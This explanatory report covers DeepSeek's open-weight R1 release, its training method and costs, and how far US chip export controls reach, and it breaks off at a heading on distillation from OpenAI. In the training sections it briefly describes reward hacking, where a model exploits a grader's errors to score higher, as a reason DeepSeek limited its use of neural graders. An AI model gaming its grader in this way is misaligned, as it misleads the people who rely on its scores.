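# DeepSeek-R1's open release and the reach of AI export controls

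## What DeepSeek released, and what export controls covered

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou and owned by High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a language model that anyone could download for free. In the company's own tests, R1 scored close to the best model then generally available from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. By then, the United States had restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China for more than two years, partly to limit Chinese work on AI, so the release was directly relevant to how much such restrictions can achieve.

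### The release and its licence

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, which determine what the model writes in reply to a given text. Most of the leading American developers keep their weights on their own machines and sell access as a hosted service. Customers send text to the model through an app, a website or a programming interface (API), and the developer can filter the answers, close accounts or withdraw the model. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's help, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

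DeepSeek (2025) released R1 for download and, on the same day, offered access through its website and an API priced at $2.19 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output.

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI started the trend with o1 in late 2024 but hid those steps from users, whereas R1 shows them. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, this difference matters for copying because a model that shows its reasoning can be used to train smaller ones.

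The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. In its model card, the page of specifications that goes with the download, DeepSeek set R1's results beside those of the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | What it contains | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics for school students, % correct | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions, % correct | 71.5 | 75.7 |
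| Codeforces | programming contests, rating | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | real faults in published software, % repaired | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several languages, % correct | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions, % correct | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and OpenAI's o1 are level on mathematics and software repair, but R1 is 17 points behind on factual recall. These figures are DeepSeek's own. OpenAI already had a successor to o1, called o3, that few people outside the company could use. On these figures, it is fair to call R1 "near-frontier", meaning close in measured ability to the best models available at the same date, but not equal to the best that American laboratories had built.

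DeepSeek released seven other models with R1. One, R1-Zero, is an experimental model trained by a shorter method, and it tends to repeat itself endlessly and mix languages. The other six are smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek took open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and trained them further on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on the AIME problems, against 63.6% for o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, but had a lower Codeforces rating (1691 against 1820).

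Who can run a version of R1 depends on its size. For the full model, Dell's catalogue copy of DeepSeek's model card lists only servers with AMD's MI300X or Nvidia's H200, which are data-centre chips. DeepSeek's sample command for the 32-billion-parameter version splits the work across two processors, and the smallest versions need far less hardware.

DeepSeek released its code and weights under the MIT licence, a short, standard licence long used for free software. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish, distribute, sublicense or sell the material, on the one condition that copies carry the copyright and permission notices. DeepSeek gives no warranty. Its release note confirms these terms and also allows API customers to use the API's outputs to train other models, which the licence text alone would not settle.

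DeepSeek wrote its own licence for its earlier models and described it in a public FAQ as an adaptation of OpenRAIL, a type of licence that lists forbidden uses of a model. R1's licence has no such list. The two Llama-based models are a partial exception. DeepSeek noted that they were built from models under Meta's licence, which sets its own conditions.

DeepSeek called the release "fully open-source". In *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, contributors disputed the label because the company had withheld some of what it used to build the model. The dispute matters little for export control, because a person needs the weights to run R1 or change how it behaves, and needs the data and tools only to rebuild it from scratch.

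### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued the first of the relevant rules in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states that the purpose was to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, nuclear weapons development, intelligence and surveillance. Exporters now needed a licence to send covered chips to China, and the Bureau would presume against granting one. The rule was unilateral, but it also applied to chips made outside the US if they were the direct product of certain American technology or software.

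The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed. Processing power, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers operated on, had to reach 4,800. Interconnect speed, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, had to reach 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions. The company rates it at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second.

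Officials included the links because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange partial results. If the links are slow, processors sit idle waiting for data. But the rule covered only chips that met both the processing-power and link-speed conditions, so Nvidia kept all of the processing power and slowed only the links. Its A800 was an A100 with the links reduced to 400 gigabytes per second, The Express Tribune reported, citing a Chinese distributor's specifications. The 2022 rule also covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to reach the threshold, but an Nvidia spokesperson said in a statement carried by Euronews (2022) that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

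The H800 applied the same idea to the next generation. It was a version for China of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip, and Fortune (2023) put its links below the 600-gigabyte threshold. The H100 performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a processing score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The H800 kept that speed for AI work, so only its slower links made it legal to export to China. DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on H800s.

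A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap. It wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The revised test dropped interconnect speed. A data-centre chip now came under the strictest tier if its processing score reached 4,800, or if the score reached 1,600 and its performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) reached 5.92. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power. The A800 and H800 both exceeded 4,800, and Nvidia (2023) told investors in a filing that both now needed a licence. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but the government told Nvidia in October that it applied to these chips immediately, Fortune (2023) reported.

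Buyers who had already received their chips kept them. The Bureau understood this risk in general terms. It defended imposing the 2022 rule without a long notice period by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile components for supercomputers. The A800 and H800 stayed outside the test for a year, which gave buyers even longer to stockpile AI chips. How many DeepSeek acquired, and when, is a question for the outside investigations.

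### Five routes by which capability spreads

AI capability passes from one holder to another through five diffusion channels: chips, rented computing, model weights, published methods and model outputs. In January 2025, no one controlled access to some of these channels, and a different party controlled access to each of the others.

The US government controlled access to the chips. Its control was strongest at the point of first sale, because few companies make such chips and all of them depend on American technology. It was weaker further down the supply chain. By 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security was citing reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. It responded by extending the licence requirement to many more countries and to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

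That extension only partly restricted rented computing. A Chinese company now needed a licence to equip its own data centre abroad with covered chips, but renting time on somebody else's chips was treated differently because no chip changed hands. When a commenter pointed out that Chinese users could send their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States, the Bureau replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate. It asked cloud companies for their views on being required to identify customers. In practice, the companies that owned the machines largely decided whether to refuse Chinese customers.

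The holder of a model's weights controls them until it publishes them. OpenAI could keep o1's weights on its own servers, and the US government could in principle forbid American companies to send weights abroad. The government had issued its first rule on this in January, though companies did not yet have to comply. Neither OpenAI nor the US government could control weights that a Chinese company trained in China, and DeepSeek gave up its own control when it published R1's weights on 20 January. Other companies could then serve the model on their own terms, and Nvidia, whose best chips China could not buy, was among those that did.

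US export regulations exclude technology that is already published or that arises from fundamental research. In 2023 the Bureau confirmed that the new restrictions on support by American citizens and companies left those exclusions in place. A developer may keep a technique secret, as OpenAI largely did with o1's training, but once someone describes it in a published paper, readers can obtain the paper without an export license.

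A hosted model's outputs pass through its provider, which can ban customers from using them to train rival models and close accounts that break the ban. OpenAI wrote such a ban into its terms and also hid o1's reasoning steps, the outputs most useful to an imitator. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning steps and allowed others to train models on its outputs. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, an English account of the company's Chinese announcement, includes this permission. It hardly matters to anyone running the downloaded weights, because no provider can see how they use the outputs.

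DeepSeek opened three of the five routes (weights, methods and outputs) in a single day, and none of them required a licence from the US government.

### Two claims under test

The chip rules are an example of supplier controls, in which the states that supply an input to AI decide who may have it. This report uses "the coalition" to mean the United States and the states that apply its chip controls or matching ones. The R1 release bears on two claims about what the coalition can achieve, one about training and one about use.

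The training claim is that withholding chips keeps near-frontier training inside the coalition. The Bureau promised less than this. Its stated aim was to limit Chinese AI for military and other harmful purposes, and a rule can serve that aim by making training slower and more expensive without preventing it. Many supporters of the controls hoped for more, however, and the 2023 rule does refer to chips used to train "frontier AI models". A near-frontier model from a developer outside the coalition counts against the claim, but how strongly depends on the hardware and on what the developer borrowed. If the developer lawfully bought its chips in the year before the H800 came under control, the result is evidence that the threshold was badly drawn. If it smuggled them, enforcement failed. If it relied on the outputs of American models, part of the capability came from inside the coalition. A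 single model cannot provide the most damaging evidence, which would be a series of near-frontier models trained on chips that the controls leave available when working as intended, with a capability lag (the months between a leading model's reaching a level of ability and another's matching it) that stays short as the older stock of chips wears out.

The use claim is that the coalition can limit what the rest of the world runs by controlling its own models. A single release can largely undermine this claim. If a near-frontier model is free to download, a user whom an American provider would refuse can run it instead, without the safeguards that exist only on the provider's servers. R1 counts fully against the claim only if the weights perform for others as DeepSeek reported, people adopt them, and the hardware to run them is within reach. The hardware condition is most doubtful for the full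 model, which needs data-centre servers, and least doubtful for the distilled models, which are weaker. Chip controls could therefore still limit large-scale use to some extent after the weights are public.

Either claim can be false while the other is true. Chip controls might hold back nine out of ten Chinese developers, but the claim about use would still be false if the tenth published even one model, because others could then use it.

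## What DeepSeek's own papers say about how R1 was trained

DeepSeek produced R1 by further training the base network of V3, a general-purpose language model it released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how V3 was trained, and a paper released with R1's weights in January 2025 describes the further training. In September 2025, the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues. The January version omitted R1's cost and hardware, which DeepSeek supplied during Nature's review.

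### The base model

Like R1, V3 has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English text. An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token, so one of this size would be very expensive to train. V3 avoids most of that expense because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In each of 58 of its 61 layers, most of the parameters are in 256 small networks called experts, and a scoring function picks eight of them for each token. One additional expert processes every token. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses the layer dimensions in DeepSeek's published configuration file to calculate that the selectable experts contain about 653 billion parameters. Because most of these experts are unused for any one token, only 37 billion parameters, or 5.5% of the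 total, are active at a time.

The scheme wastes chips if the scoring function sends most tokens to a few popular experts. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training objective, which tends to make the model slightly worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a correction added to each expert's score. It lowered the correction after a training step in which the expert was overloaded and raised it when the expert was underused.

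DeepSeek also carried out most of V3's multiplications on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. The shorter numbers are less precise, and the H800 loses more precision because it keeps only about 14 bits when it sums their products. In one of DeepSeek's tests, the resulting error reached nearly 2%. To limit these errors, the engineers scaled the numbers in small groups and moved the running totals into 32-bit storage at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (the measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a 16-bit run.

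V3 also saves memory. A language model stores some numbers for every earlier token so that it does not have to recompute them. V3 compresses these to 576 numbers per token in each layer, based on the dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, while a conventional design with the same dimensions would store 32,768. The saving matters most when the model writes long answers, so the design suited a reasoning model well.

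### Working around slow links

A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but requires a lot of communication. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so most tokens had to travel to other chips and back at almost every layer. Epoch AI estimated that delivering the tokens to their experts would take about 11 days over the whole training run if all the traffic went over the network between servers. Returning the results and repeating the exchange for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, could take longer than the 55-day run itself. DeepSeek reported that communication took about as long as computation before its engineers addressed the problem.

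The chips inside each server exchanged data at 160 gigabytes per second, while the servers exchanged data at 50. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. It sent the token over the slower network once for each server, then moved it between chips over the faster internal links. DeepSeek also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that had each chip compute on one batch of data while another was in transit. It reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for handling traffic and sent part of the data in 8-bit form. It also saved enough memory to avoid splitting individual calculations across several chips, a common technique that requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

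DeepSeek's design shows that a capable team could work around the slow links that the 2022 chip rule relied on. But DeepSeek had to devote about 15% of each chip's processing units to communication, and the engineering was difficult. The rule explains only part of this difficulty. It slowed the links inside the servers, but the network between servers was slower still and would have been a bottleneck for a cluster of unrestricted H100s too. DeepSeek published no comparison run on H100s, so nobody outside the company can say how much efficiency it lost to the H800's slower links.

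### Learning to reason from checkable answers

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, the experimental model, using only reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek gave V3's base network problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, without worked solutions to imitate. It used a short template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer.

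For every problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known result and ran each piece of code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and the program added a reward for following the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as the grader because, over long training, a model tends to exploit the grader's errors and score higher without giving better answers, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are difficult to check automatically.

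The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), rates each answer against the other answers to the same problem:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, std is the standard deviation, and A_i is the answer's "advantage". Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and all of them follow the format. The format reward is then the same for every answer and can be left out, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. The program then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. It caps the size of each change and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

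If all 16 answers to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve hard problems some of the time.

GRPO's main attraction is that it uses less computing power and memory. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward an answer will earn. GRPO uses the group average instead of that prediction. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, the older method did nearly as well after careful tuning, but it needed more memory and computation.

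R1-Zero wrote 512 answers to 32 problems in each training step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The answers also grew longer. The model increasingly went back over its own work, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, accuracy and answer length both jumped.

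In DeepSeek's account, the base model could already produce plausible solutions before reinforcement learning, which picked out and strengthened the good ones. DeepSeek notes that V3's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. Epoch AI likewise argued that building a good base model was most of the difficulty.

### From R1-Zero to R1

Besides mixing languages, R1-Zero was hard to read and did poorly at general requests. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base network in four steps:

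1. It collected several thousand readable solutions. The source was R1-Zero's own correct answers, which human annotators and V3 rewrote in a conversational style. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base network on them, meaning that it trained the network to imitate these examples.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for reasoning in a single language.
3. It sampled many answers from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. To these it added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, and it fine-tuned the base network on the whole set.
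4. It ran a final round of 1,700 reinforcement learning steps. In the last 400, DeepSeek added general requests, with neural networks scoring the answers for helpfulness and safety. It kept this part short because longer training led to reward hacking.

| Test | R1-Zero | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % correct | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
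| GPQA Diamond, % correct | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests), % of comparisons won | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was already within two points of R1 on competition mathematics and ahead of it on graduate-level science. R1's longer training mainly made the model more pleasant to use, but it also improved performance in programming contests. Although Guo and colleagues call the last step's gains in code and mathematics marginal, that step raised the model's Codeforces rating by 283 points.

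The papers give enough detail for a competent team to attempt the same training, including the reward rules, group size, learning rate and number of steps. DeepSeek released only samples of its training data, so other teams would have to assemble most of the training problems themselves.

### R1 and o1 in January 2025

DeepSeek compared R1 with OpenAI's o1, though much stronger models have since replaced both. R1 also scored 97.3% to o1's 96.4% on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, and 65.9% to 63.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, o1 led by 91.8% to 90.8%. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks with scores for both models and found o1 ahead on six. Two of those six are different measures of the same Codeforces contests, so counting Codeforces once leaves each model ahead on five.

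A developer that tests its own model has some freedom to choose flattering tests, so Epoch AI expected o1 to be slightly better than R1 overall. DeepSeek also used OpenAI's published scores for o1 instead of running the model itself, explaining that the API was difficult to reach from mainland China.

Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek removed any text that shared ten consecutive tokens with a test question or its reference solution. This eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek acknowledged that the filter misses paraphrases and that questions from tests published before 2024 may remain in the data.

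People outside the company also tested R1. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare anonymous answers from different models. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the site's ranking that corrects for length and formatting. In September, Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that when researchers tried R1 on scientific tasks such as analysing data, it was not the most accurate model but was among the best at balancing ability with cost.

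R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and it performed worse when the user included examples in the question. It was only modestly better than V3 at software repair, where tests run slowly and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning.

### Chip hours, dollars and operations

DeepSeek converted its chip hours into dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 per H800 hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
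|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero: 512 chips for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: 512 chips for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
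| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip hours, or 3.7 days on that cluster, so all 14.8 trillion tokens took a little under two months.

Many reports in September 2025, including CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, gave R1's price as $294,000. That amount covers only turning V3's base network into R1 and excludes the cost of V3, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The two costs total $5.87 million, of which the reasoning stage accounts for 5%. A developer without a model like V3 would also have to pay for the other 95% or download someone else's base model.

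These totals cover only the rental price of the chip hours used in the successful runs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that its total leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. Neither total includes salaries or hardware purchases. DeepSeek also used an early R1-series model when fine-tuning V3, and the 5,000 hours listed for that stage are far too few to include a run like R1-Zero's. The R1 table has no line for failed attempts, although the supplementary file of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* has a section on them.

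Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a run, is a better basis for comparing models because it does not depend on rental prices. A common approximation multiplies the active parameters by the number of tokens and by six. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and in about four more operations when the training program works out the adjustments. For V3, this gives:

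6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek's model and performed markedly worse. Epoch attributed the difference to DeepSeek's better design and perhaps better data. A fixed limit on computing power therefore holds a developer back less as training methods improve.

### What outsiders can check

Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true size of its training runs. Anyone can partly check this by inspecting the published weights to confirm the number of active parameters, but the weights do not show how many tokens DeepSeek used, on which chips, or for how long.

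Epoch AI tested V3's figures for consistency, assuming that an H800 can perform 1.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, 2,048 chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 55 days. The estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations for training V3 are about 23% of that, or about 17% at the faster H800 speed implied by the figures earlier in this report. Both shares are low, so the reported hours were more than enough to train a model of this design. Epoch found no evidence of underreporting and concluded that the real question was why the run had been so expensive. However, the check depends on DeepSeek's own token count, which Epoch could only judge reasonable for a model of this size.

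The outside evidence on R1's $294,000 cost is weaker. Before DeepSeek disclosed the amount, Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million, but it had to guess the batch size, which it called its biggest source of uncertainty. It assumed 65,536 answers per step, while DeepSeek later reported 512. Epoch's estimate implied about 2 trillion generated tokens for the first round of reinforcement learning. Under DeepSeek's reported settings, R1-Zero would have generated only about 0.2 trillion even if every answer had reached the length limit. If DeepSeek's hours are right, its chips did at most about half as much useful arithmetic per hour as Epoch assumed. That is plausible, because generating text one token at a time uses such chips inefficiently, but it would also mean that the two cost figures are close partly by accident.

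Peer review let outside scientists question the method and ask for missing details, but they did not inspect DeepSeek's data centre. The method is the easiest part to verify because other teams can try it. One researcher told Gibney that the evidence for pure reinforcement learning was by then "fairly clear".

In the later version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek also disclosed that it had prepared for R1 by experimenting with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model on A100 chips, which the 2022 export rule covered. DeepSeek did not say when it had acquired the chips, how many it had used or for how long, and the $294,000 does not include them.

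DeepSeek also admitted that some of the web pages used in V3's main training contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly. It said that this training used only ordinary web pages and e-books, and denied deliberately adding text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase. V3's data ended in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so the crawled pages could include output from OpenAI's earlier models but not from o1. DeepSeek's denial covers only the main training, not the fine-tuning data it used afterwards, part of which it carried over from V3 to R1.

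## What outside investigators found about DeepSeek's chips and training data

R1's published weights contain no record of the chips DeepSeek trained it on, and only faint clues about where the training text came from. If DeepSeek used smuggled chips, or trained on answers collected from American models, then R1 depended on the coalition more than the company's papers suggest. Analysts, journalists, a committee of the US Congress and OpenAI have investigated both possibilities. Some of their claims rest on public documents, but many rest on unnamed sources or on evidence that OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek, has not published.

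### Chips that DeepSeek could buy legally

High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, bought many AI chips before the US restricted them. It had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, according to a Financial Times report cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The only four other companies in China with that many were major technology companies. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, dates the purchase to 2021. The House Select Committee on China, which investigated DeepSeek in 2025, gives the same number and cites a technical paper by the company's engineers. The US did not control exports of the A100 until October 2022, so High-Flyer broke no rule by buying these chips.

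The evidence about the H800s is less direct. Chinese companies could buy them from Nvidia for about a year, until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in that year exceeded $9 billion, although CSIS notes that this figure includes chips with little use in AI. The Information reported that the A800 and H800 were so close to the original chips that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023.

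The design of V3 also suggests that DeepSeek used H800s, because a company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to work so hard to get around slow links. CSIS credits this argument to the industry analyst Ben Thompson. It accepts that DeepSeek must have used many H800s and that a developer could train a model as good as V3 on H800s alone.

However, the argument does not show that DeepSeek used only H800s. V3's final run used 2,048 chips, and its design is no evidence of which machines DeepSeek used for earlier experiments, generating data or serving customers. Some of the engineering would have helped on H100s too. DeepSeek would also have had a reason to hide any H100s, since admitting to them would mean admitting to a breach of US law. CSIS noted that some Chinese news reports claimed DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s. According to Gibney, DeepSeek says it trained R1 "mainly"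 on H800s. The company has disclosed one exception, its preparatory experiments on A100s.

In January 2026, the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about internal records it had obtained from Nvidia. According to one of them, V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training", which matches DeepSeek's account of both the chip and the hours. The record would be strong evidence if Nvidia had measured the hours itself, but its staff may have copied the figure from DeepSeek's paper. The figure is identical to the one DeepSeek published in December 2024, and the letter does not explain how Nvidia's staff arrived at it.

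According to the letter, Nvidia's technical staff also helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. Nvidia's stated purpose was to promote its "ecosystem" and improve its products. Nvidia was treating DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial customer at the time, so this was not secret or unusual. But it means that DeepSeek had outside help in working around the H800's limits.

### The estimate of 60,000 chips

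Most later claims about DeepSeek's chips go back to a single estimate. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. CSIS attributes the count to anonymous industry sources. Adding High-Flyer's A100s brings the total to 60,000:

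| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | never |

If the estimate is right, DeepSeek and High-Flyer could have bought 50,000 of these chips without breaking any American rule. Half of the total would be H20s, which have more memory than the H100. Patel and colleagues describe the H20 as efficient for running finished models.

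The 10,000 H100s are the only chips in the table that suggest a violation, but they do not prove one. "Access" could include rented chips, and Patel and colleagues wrote that the stock was spread over several places, though they believed DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres. Without a purchase record or a location for the H100s, an outsider cannot tell whether DeepSeek smuggled them, used them legally abroad or never had them.

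Patel and colleagues also estimated that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. CSIS gives the server cost as $1.63 billion, or about $27,000 for each of the 60,000 chips. That is a plausible price for a chip and its share of a server, which suggests that the total comes from multiplying the chip count by a price. If so, the total is not separate evidence for the count. Patel and colleagues said they were "confident" of a much lower figure, that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips.

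Both amounts cover all the machines, which High-Flyer also used for trading and DeepSeek used for research and serving customers. They are therefore consistent with the $5.87 million that DeepSeek reported for the successful training runs of V3 and R1.

Alongside the estimate, Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek's January paper had omitted R1's computing power to avoid revealing how many chips the company had. That inference has held up poorly. DeepSeek later reported that the reasoning stage needed only 512 H800s, and even Epoch AI's higher estimate of about $1 million would pay for only 500,000 chip hours at $2 an hour, which 10,000 H800s could supply in about two days.

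DeepSeek seems to have been short of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that bans on chip shipments were. After R1's release, DeepSeek had outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of computing capacity was far more likely. A shortage would make an enormous secret stock less likely, but R1 attracted users so quickly that DeepSeek could have run short with either 20,000 or 60,000 chips.

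### The House committee's report

In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published in April 2025, the House Select Committee on China said that DeepSeek's model appeared to run on Nvidia chips and "reportedly" used tens of thousands that were under US restrictions at the time of the report. The endnotes show that the committee took its chip counts from the SemiAnalysis estimate, so the report does not confirm that estimate independently.

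"Currently restricted" is also a poor guide to whether DeepSeek broke the law, because it includes A100s and H800s that Nvidia could freely sell when High-Flyer and DeepSeek were buying them. The H20 came under export controls only that month. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Nvidia expected to write down up to $5.5 billion because of the new restrictions, and the committee's recommendations still included adding the H20 to the controls.

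The committee's most specific smuggling claim is that authorities in Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. It cited a Reuters article whose headline reports that Singapore had charged three people with fraud in a case the media had linked to Nvidia chips. In another Reuters headline in the endnotes, a Singaporean minister says the servers in the case "may contain" such chips. Among the committee's sources for the case, only a headline from the technology site Tom's Hardware names DeepSeek as the destination.

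The committee also pointed out that Singapore accounts for a much larger share of Nvidia's sales than of its shipments. CSIS puts the shares at 18% by billing address and 2% by shipping address. This gap shows that many customers pay through Singapore and take delivery elsewhere, but not that the chips went to China, let alone to DeepSeek. The US Commerce Department was investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore, according to press reports the committee cited.

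The evidence for chip smuggling into China in general is better. Industry sources told CSIS that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024, and journalists from The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of transactions worth more than $100 million. DeepSeek could therefore have found H100s on the black market before it released V3 in December 2024, but none of this evidence identifies it as a buyer.

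The House Select Committee on China used more certain language as it repeated its claim about DeepSeek's chips. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said that the chips "may have been obtained in circumvention of U.S. export controls". Nine days later, its newsletter, *The Select* (2025), stated as fact that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek. In a later report, the committee wrote that the April investigation had "revealed" training on restricted chips.

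### The Blackwell allegation of 2026

A more serious allegation came in February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper (Telegraph India, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). The official said the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the US expected the company to remove technical traces of them.

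The US did not allow Blackwell exports to China, so Blackwell chips there would be strong evidence of a violation. But the official spoke anonymously and declined to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

An official finding against DeepSeek could have brought more evidence into the open. An interagency panel approved adding the company to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. But Stan reported in June that the administration had delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing (*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026).

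If true, the Blackwell allegation would show that the stricter 2023 rules had failed to keep banned chips from DeepSeek and that the company still wanted American hardware. It would not change the account of R1, which DeepSeek had released 13 months earlier.

### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

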